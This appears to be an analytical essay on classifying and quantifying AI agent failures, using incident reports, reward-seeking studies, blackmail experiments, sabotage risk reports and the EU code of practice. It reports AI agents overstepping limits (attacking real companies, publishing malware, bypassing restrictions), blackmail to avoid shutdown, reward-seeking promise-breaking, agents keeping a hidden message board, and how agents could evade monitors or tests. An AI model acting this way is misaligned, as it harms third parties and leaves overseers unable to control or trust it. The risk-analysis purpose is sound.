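Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company. But the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network, so the model assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When investigators reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had misread the situation, so "mistake" is a fair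 label.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised that this was wrong and stopped its attack, but in most reruns it carried on, so the good outcome was partly luck.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

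Investigators tested whether the evidence was too weak to show that the systems were real by giving each piece, without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. The crew at Three Mile Island had also explained away one reading after another, but investigators there couldn't show the readings to an identical crew that had not yet formed a view.

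The reruns gave conflicting answers about what would have stopped Mythos 5.

| Change made before the rerun | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger hints that the internet was real, as the model was about to commit to its plan | The reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but the model went beyond the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| One line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | The model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
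| A reminder, immediately before the next action, that only named systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

If the model had merely misread the situation, stronger hints should have changed its actions and not just its words. The plain statement did change its actions, so the model wasn't indifferent to whether the target was real either. Anthropic settled on the descriptions "biased reasoning" (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and "recklessness" (risking harm to finish a task). In human terms, this lies somewhere between a mistake and a violation. The evidence doesn't establish that the model honestly took the internet for a simulation, as "mistake" presumes, or that it recognised the internet as real, as "violation" presumes.

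The deviations were goal-directed only in the narrow sense that the models' actions were directed at finishing the assigned exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, so seven runs would be a rate of about one in 70 million. But almost none of those transcripts involved both a hacking task and an accidental internet connection. When Anthropic recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

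### Agents that work around an obstacle

The more common incidents are smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
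- getting round limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says the cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as web searches and data collection. Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning working around a restriction instead of stopping when the task can't be finished as given.

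A person who did this at a nuclear plant would have committed a violation, probably what Hudson and colleagues call a situational one, where the job is hard to do within the rules. That assumes the agent treated the restriction as a rule, but it may have treated it as just another technical obstacle, like a broken link. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, which suggests that the agents misread the situation. It also accepts that users set ambiguous tasks every day, so better wording in tests would leave much of the problem unsolved.

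OpenAI's incidents are harder to classify because less is known about the agents' reasoning. The Foretellix CTO Blog, written by a specialist in testing chips and self-driving cars, describes two reports the company published in July 2026. One concerned an internal model, built for long tasks, that misbehaved while staff were using it. The other concerned models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. The break-in could be a mistake or a violation, depending on whether the models believed Hugging Face was part of the test.

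Outside researchers revealed a third case. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months. The agents made over 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already shared.

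Random failure can't explain 15,000 edits to one obscure site. In Hägele and colleagues' terms this is bias, a consistent departure from what the developers intended. But the consistency doesn't show what the agents were trying to do. They may only have found a convenient place to leave notes, though calling the board "private" suggests that they wanted to hide something. Investigators could learn more from the records that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about its tools.

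### Reward-seeking in successive versions of one model

Evidence that a system deviates in pursuit of a goal has to show that its behaviour changes when the goal calls for something different. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It studies reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which the paper calls reward-seeking. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

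Højmark and colleagues tested how far a model was reward-seeking by changing what it had learned about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and users preferred the alternative, while in the other these preferences were swapped. The model was reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

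The researchers first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed little, which makes it unlikely that they had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

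The most striking test concerned honesty. A model had promised its supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after documents saying the grader rewards finishing tasks | Broke the promise after documents saying the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high with the first set of documents as with the second, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The late version broke the promise almost as often with no documents as with the first set, so its difference came more from the second set reducing promise-breaking than from the first set increasing it.

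If a person did this, it would be a violation. The evidence for a purpose is much stronger here than in the incidents, because changing the expected reward changed the act. That evidence doesn't show that the model regarded the promise as binding, or that it valued reward in itself. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim.

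The result is also limited because the versions tested lacked the safety training that released models normally get. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

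### Why such a habit could spread in training

Nobody has to reward grader-watching directly for it to become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, for a trait that passes on unchanged,

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

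The covariance is positive when attempts that show the trait tend to earn more. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model considers what the grader wants in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the rest. The average reward is 0.52 and the covariance is 0.016, so the share of attempts that show the trait rises by about 3 percentage points, to 23%. After ten such rounds with the same success rates, the share would reach about 61%.

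*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the idea in a model small enough for exact calculation. The experiments kept the reward the same and varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. A trait that doesn't appear in any attempt can't spread, even if it would be highly rewarded.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 training steps cover 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works for one kind gets 10 steps of reinforcement, while working out what the grader rewards could benefit from all 1,000. Similarly,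 in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking became dominant given enough variety, even when it started out very rare.

Van der Weij and colleagues also checked their framework on real training runs. Still, a general habit spreads only if it earns more reward than doing the task well, and that depends on how easily the graders are fooled. In Olmo 3's training, the habit may not have done so.

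### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence of AI systems acting against people comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests, which placed models in a simulated company and gave them reasons to resist their instructions, such as a threat of replacement or conflicting goals. In one run, Claude Opus 4 learned from internal emails that it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail attempts and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios, and related behaviour in other companies' models.

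The obvious criticism is that the scenarios were contrived. The experimenters supplied the threat, the secret and the means of using it, and few office assistants will ever encounter all three together. This is a strong reason not to quote 96% as a rate of blackmail. In ATHEANA's terms, the figure is the probability of an unsafe action in a context built to provoke it, and the experiment did not measure how often that context occurs.

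The fact that the tests are contrived is a weaker objection to the claim that models can do this at all. The Halden researchers also contrived their accidents, by removing the readings crews relied on, and still learned something about crews. The more serious difficulty with AI is that a model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues found models that noticed the set-up of a reward-seeking test and chose the answer they expected evaluators to like. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or might act as the scenario seems to call for.

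Anthropic's later explanation makes the second possibility more plausible. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that newer models no longer do it.

Blackmail by an employee would be called a malevolent act, which implies a motive such as wanting to survive or to hurt someone. If Anthropic is right, the model may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The difference matters for predicting when the blackmail would happen again, but the executive would be harmed either way.

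Incidents outside such experiments are a partial check. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI models, excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. But 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so the catalogue reflects which companies publish more than which models misbehave. Anthropic's follow-up work has also moved towards more ordinary failures, including agents that alter records, hide a code change or mislabel a transcript.

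### Human labels and what they presume

| Case | Closest human class | What the label presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that change from run to run | Slip | A right intention behind the wrong answer |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the same name as its target | Mistake | That knowing the attack was unauthorised would have stopped it, which the reruns largely support |
| The research model takes the internet for a replica | Mistake | That it would reliably have stopped on learning the truth, which most reruns don't support |
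| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Mistake or violation | Either an honest belief in the simulation or knowledge that it was real |
| Agents get round limits on data and tools | Violation | That they treated the limits as rules |
| Agents use a wiki as a message board | Violation | An intention to keep the messages from people |
| A late version of o3 breaks a promise | Violation | That it treated the promise as binding; the reruns do support a benefit as the reason |
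| Claude Opus 4 threatens an executive | Malevolent act | A motive of its own, as opposed to a pattern from its training text |

Investigators usually sort human errors by asking people what they were trying to do, but this works badly on AI models. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. When told its answers were private, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of them, compared with 13% otherwise.

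Monitoring the model's reasoning as it works has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the incidents. These monitors look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in the model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed Mythos 5's, because its repeated statements that the environment was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

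## What changes in a risk calculation when an AI component pursues a goal?

Investigators often can't tell whether an AI agent failed by chance, misread its situation or was pursuing some aim. An analyst assessing the agent's risk still needs a number, even though each explanation leads to a different calculation.

In the examples below, a company uses an AI agent to install software updates, and a failure is an update that switches off a security check. The numbers are invented.

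### Random failure

The simplest model treats the agent like a pump, with a fixed probability *p* of failing on each request. Suppose it handles 10,000 test requests without a failure. This doesn't show that *p* is zero, but a high *p* would make such a clean run unlikely. The analyst can find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁴

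With 95% confidence, the agent fails on fewer than about 1 request in 3,300. For any large number of tests without a failure, the 95% bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

This bound may not be reassuring for a fast agent. An agent that handles 100,000 requests a year and fails at the bound will switch off the check about 30 times a year. Testing cannot practically demonstrate much lower rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) mentions the aviation requirement that catastrophic failures have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

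The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 10,000 results without a failure come from running 100 requests 100 times each, they cover only 100 requests and could miss a kind of request that the agent nearly always gets wrong.

### Failure in a misleading situation

Suppose the company's records sometimes list the security check as obsolete when it is still needed. An agent that reads such a record switches off the check half the time, and it never fails otherwise. The testers wrote tidy records, so only 1 test request in 100,000 includes a misleading one. Real records are messier, and 1 real request in 100 includes one.

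The average probability of failure per test is 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶. The chance that all 10,000 tests are clean is therefore

(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.95

In real use the failure rate is 10⁻² × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻³, or 1 request in 200. That is about 17 times the bound from the clean tests. The statistics were correct for the test requests but did not apply to the real ones.

More tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to find the problem, because even after 100,000 tests there would be about a 61% chance of having seen no failures. A tester who thought of the misleading record could write 100 requests that contain it and would see about 50 failures. The tester could then check the company's files to see how common such records are. ATHEANA takes this approach.

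The same problem affects redundancy. Suppose the company has a second copy of the agent review each update, and each copy fails on 1 request in 1,000. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate that both fail on 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ of requests. But if the failures all occur in the same 0.2% of requests, and each copy fails on half of those, the result is

0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

which is 500 times higher. A majority vote among three copies would be no better than a single copy. In the difficult requests, at least two of the three fail half the time, so the vote goes wrong on 0.002 × 0.5 = 10⁻³ of all requests.

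A different kind of check would help more than a third copy of the agent. A simple program could test after each update whether the security check still runs. If the program missed the problem one time in 20, regardless of the records, the combined failure rate of the program and the two copies would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Using a third copy instead, and requiring all three to approve, would give 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

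Copies of one model don't necessarily fail together, because failure also depends on what each copy has read. In Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 incident, fresh copies recognised evidence of real systems far more often than the model had during the incident. A copy that reviews only the update, without the misleading record, may therefore be more independent than one that reviews the whole file. Analysts would have to measure this independence, because they have no reason to assume it when the reviewer is the same model.

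### Goal-directed deviation

In the third model the agent switches off the check on purpose, because doing so serves some aim. The aim could be as modest as finishing a task that the check is blocking. The calculation has two parts:

P(harm) = *w* × *h*

Here *w* is the probability that the agent tries, and *h* is the probability that harm follows if it does. With *w* = 0.01 and *h* = 0.2, the result is 2 × 10⁻³.

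In this formula, *w* can mean two quite different things, although the formula looks like the one for a misleading situation. The table shows the consequences over 1,000 requests, assuming nobody steps in after a failed attempt.

| Meaning of *w* = 0.01 | Average number of attempts | Average number of harmful updates | Chance of at least one harmful update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries on 1% of requests, independently each time | 10 | 2 | 86% |
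| There is a 1% chance that this version of the agent tries on every request | 10 | 2 | 1% |

In the second row, there is a 99% chance of no attempts and a 1% chance of 1,000 attempts, about 200 of which succeed. Running more copies of the agent doesn't average out this risk, because they all have the same disposition. A risk assessment that gave only the average would hide the difference between the two rows, even though the first company should prepare for regular small losses and the second for an unlikely but very bad year.

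The result in the second case also depends on detection. If staff notice every failed attempt and withdraw the agent after its first failure, an agent that always tries will make an average of 0.25 harmful updates instead of 200. The figure of 200 is therefore realistic only if failed attempts leave no trace or nobody acts on them.

The value of *h* depends on the company's defences, and an agent that can see those defences may choose when to try. Suppose the company monitors 80% of requests closely, so that an attempt on one of them succeeds only 2.5% of the time. On the other 20% an attempt succeeds 90% of the time. The average is

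*h* = 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.2

An agent that attempts harm on a random 1% of requests causes it on 0.2% of all requests, as before. One that attempts harm equally often, but only on unmonitored requests, causes it on 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of all requests. This difference illustrates Cox's objection to multiplying threat by vulnerability. As with the two targets, improving monitoring where it already exists would not reduce harm from the second agent.

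### Why tests may not reveal *w*

An agent that attempts a violation only when it expects to succeed may behave well in tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests.

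The institute adds that the suspicion rose sharply in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. If suspicion were spread evenly, it would weaken the evidence only slightly. For example, if the update agent always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects 29% of 10,000 tests, the other 7,100 clean tests still put an upper limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ on the rate of attempts.

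Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 tests give the update agent a worthwhile opportunity, and it suspects that 90 of those are tests. That leaves 10 informative tests. If all 10 are clean, the probability of an attempt, given an opportunity, could still be as high as about 26%. A developer could truthfully cite 10,000 clean tests and still know very little about *w*.

Given Mythos Preview's suspicions, a developer needs other evidence before treating a clean test as representative of real behaviour. The suspicions don't show that the model would have behaved differently without them.

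### When to assume an attempt

One response is to set *w* to 1, as security analysts do when they assume an attacker will strike. The risk in the example becomes 0.2, 100 times the earlier figure. As with sabotage, however, it is no longer a failure rate.

Assuming an attempt is a good way to choose between defences. If one monitoring system cuts *h* by a factor of ten and another by a factor of two, the first is better whether *w* is 1 or 0.0001, provided the agent tries equally often under both. Staff can also measure *h* by staging attempts or instructing the agent to make them, although staged attempts may be less skilful than real ones. Assuming an attempt is also sensible when a single success would be catastrophic. The same applies when the developer is about to replace the model, since an estimate of *w* for the old version may not apply to the new one.

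Setting *w* to 1 assumes that the agent is trying to do damage, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to use it at all. Most employees would look alarming under the same assumption. The assumption can also distort priorities. In these examples, misleading records cause a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻³, compared with 2 × 10⁻³ from deliberate attempts, so cleaning up the records could prevent more harm, but an analyst who set *w* to 1 would spend the money on stopping attempts.

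A middle course is to calculate how large *w* would have to be to change the decision. Deliberate attempts are as harmful as misleading records when *w* × 0.2 = 0.005, which gives *w* = 0.025. The company then only has to judge whether *w* is above or below 0.025, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

### A PRA method for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted nuclear-style PRA to general-purpose AI. They think standard failure-rate calculations are insufficient because an AI system can fail in ways its designers did not anticipate, and because its behaviour changes with new versions and further training. Analysts also can't calculate a model's failure probability from its parts, the way they can for a power grid.

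Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to look for incompetence-based hazards, where the system fails at something people want, and competence-based hazards, where it succeeds at something they don't want. The two can combine, as when a system plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan. The researchers expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms, and note that ordinary measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence-based ones.

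Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, knowledge, access and possible effects. They write scenarios that lead from one of these to a harm, and estimate a probability for each step. A simplified example is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

The middle term is roughly *w* and the last is *h*. The first term is useful because an argument that a model lacks a necessary skill can lower the total without any claim about the model's aims. Assessors then assign the scenario to one of nine likelihood levels, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 at the top to anything less likely than 1 in 10¹² at the bottom.

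The method can represent all three models, but its arithmetic is closest to the second, a chain of conditional probabilities. The multiplication doesn't make *w* depend on *h*, so assessors have to remember that an agent may wait for a weak defence. The broad levels are a sensible response to the lack of data, but they can't remove the uncertainty. If assessors know the probability of each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, they know the product only to within a factor of 1,000.

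A nuclear PRA adds the frequencies of all the paths that lead to core damage, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues summarise each group of scenarios by the highest risk level among them. This keeps an average from hiding a serious scenario. But ten separate scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the same severity, would get the same summary as one of them, although the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 100. A separate table shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood, so a reader could notice the difference.

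Wisakanto and colleagues published the method with a spreadsheet that was still in initial user testing. They reported favourable comments from risk specialists but no comparison of its estimates with what later happened.

### Sabotage risk reports

Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might do deliberate damage, and has since published similar reports on newer models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. According to the report, a model might do this because it persistently pursues dangerous goals, because it pursues them occasionally in some situations, or because it makes a more innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

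These causes correspond fairly well to the models above, but most of the argument is about the first. It has four main claims.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that persist across situations | *w* |
| Tests, monitoring and examination of the model's internal workings found no evidence of such goals | *w* |
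| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these checks | How far the evidence on *w* can be trusted |
| The model has limited ability to reason in ways people can't follow and to carry out complex long-term plans, which makes it hard to get past the safeguards | *h* |

Anthropic therefore estimates *w* instead of assuming an attempt, and then argues that *h* is also low. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible", but doesn't give a probability.

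The third claim matters more than its place in the list suggests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before testing there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a model without them always passes. If a model with such goals would pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the probability to

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

If a model could hide its goals well enough to pass the assessment 90% of the time, the probability that it has hidden goals would be about 4.5% after a pass, hardly lower than before. A pass is good evidence only if a model with hidden goals would be unlikely to pass.

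The third and fourth claims both depend on the model's abilities being limited. If Anthropic has underestimated those abilities, the model may be better both at hiding its goals and at getting past the safeguards. An analyst who multiplied a small *w* by a small *h* as if the two estimates were independent would repeat the mistake of assuming that two copies fail independently.

Anthropic relies partly on its experience with earlier models. It argues that if a similar model such as Opus 4.5 had been pursuing dangerous goals, its wide use would probably have revealed warning signs. Anthropic accepts that this would not hold for a model that decided it could not risk being caught, but thinks models at that level were very unlikely to become so cautious without some failures along the way. It also warns that the argument doesn't automatically apply to future models.

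The case is weaker for goals that appear only in certain situations. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the case depends more on "the precise distribution of scenarios we test", which is the problem of the misleading records. For these goals, Anthropic relies more on its safeguards, and so on a low *h*.

METR's external *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) questions the estimate of *w*, suggesting that Anthropic may have been overconfident about the model's propensities, meaning how inclined it is to behave in certain ways. If so, the reassurance in Anthropic's report depends more on the model's limited abilities, and that argument weakens as models become more capable.

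The later reports have kept this division. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has separate parts on the training process and on relevant capabilities, including keeping secrets. The company's August 2026 report goes further and divides the expected harm by source, into known misbehaviour, undiscovered misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and undiscovered misalignment limited to certain contexts. For each source, Anthropic considers how likely it is and whether safeguards would prevent the harm.

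The same report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose 50-fold. Verbal ratings do let Anthropic avoid claiming precision it doesn't have, and a change in rating at least shows whether the estimated risk rose or fell.

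### The EU code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI covers both failure rates and goals. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

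The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to the most advanced AI models, lists ten propensities that developers should consider as possible sources of risk. Some, such as a lack of reliable performance, fit the random model of failure. Others fit the goal-directed model, such as harmful resistance to having goals changed, seeking power, and colluding with other AI systems. "Lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties, could fit any of the three models, since an agent might break a law by accident, through a misunderstanding or on purpose.

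Signatories agree to evaluate these propensities alongside the model's capabilities, using methods that minimise the chance of the model deceiving its testers. They also estimate the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid, or a numerical range, so Anthropic's verbal ratings would be an acceptable format.

The rules on when a risk is acceptable depend less on *w*. Developers must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. A developer could therefore place a model in a high tier because of what it can do, whatever its inclinations, which is close to assuming an attempt. Developers must also leave a safety margin in case tests fail to reveal what a model can do, or someone or something circumvents the safeguards.

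The chapter is more specific about human attackers. It requires developers to name the attackers their security should withstand, including outsiders not working for a state. It describes these outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Naming the attackers serves the same purpose as a nuclear plant's design basis threat.

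Another provision relies on a stronger assumption about propensities. Developers can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no known difference in propensities that would materially increase the risk. This is reasonable for random failures, which tests can reveal, but less reassuring for a hidden aim, because *w* may differ without anyone knowing. The chapter tells developers to allow for uncertainty about the older model, but it can't specify how much allowance is enough.

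### The case for a plain failure rate

One argument for using a plain failure rate for an agent that installs updates is that a rate measured in real use includes failures of every kind. If the agent switches off the check on 5 requests in 1,000, the company can predict roughly 500 failures in the next 100,000 requests without knowing why they happen. The misleading records caused trouble because the bound came from tests that lacked them. In real use, a trial of 1,000 requests would have a 99.3% chance of showing at least one failure.

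A rate can also be estimated without a theory of the model's goals. Two teams that count the same failures should get nearly the same rate, whereas two panels estimating *w* could easily differ by a factor of 100. The company can compare the agent's rate with that of the staff or software the agent replaces. And if most AI errors are scattered, as Hägele and colleagues found for many tasks, an analyst who concentrates on hidden aims may neglect everyday failures.

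The EU code could help provide such data, since its signatories look for patterns in how people use their models, including near misses. Near misses are more common than serious harm, so analysts can start counting them sooner.

These arguments are convincing for frequent, visible and reversible failures. They are much less so for the following cases:

- **Rare catastrophes.** The company can't learn the rate of an accident that it can't afford to have once.
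- **Concealed failures.** Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes and 10 deliberate changes. If staff notice 90% of the mistakes but only 10% of the deliberate changes, they will count 91 failures, of which just one was deliberate. The total is only 17% too low, but the deliberate part is too low by a factor of ten.
- **Changed opportunities.** An agent that never had access to the payment system has a perfect record of not misusing it. Giving it access makes that record nearly irrelevant.

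An analyst can use both approaches for the same agent. For updates that staff can reverse in an hour, a failure rate measured on real requests is enough. For the few permissions that could cause lasting damage, such as the power to switch off the company's monitoring, it is safer to assume the agent will try to misuse them and test whether the defences would stop it.
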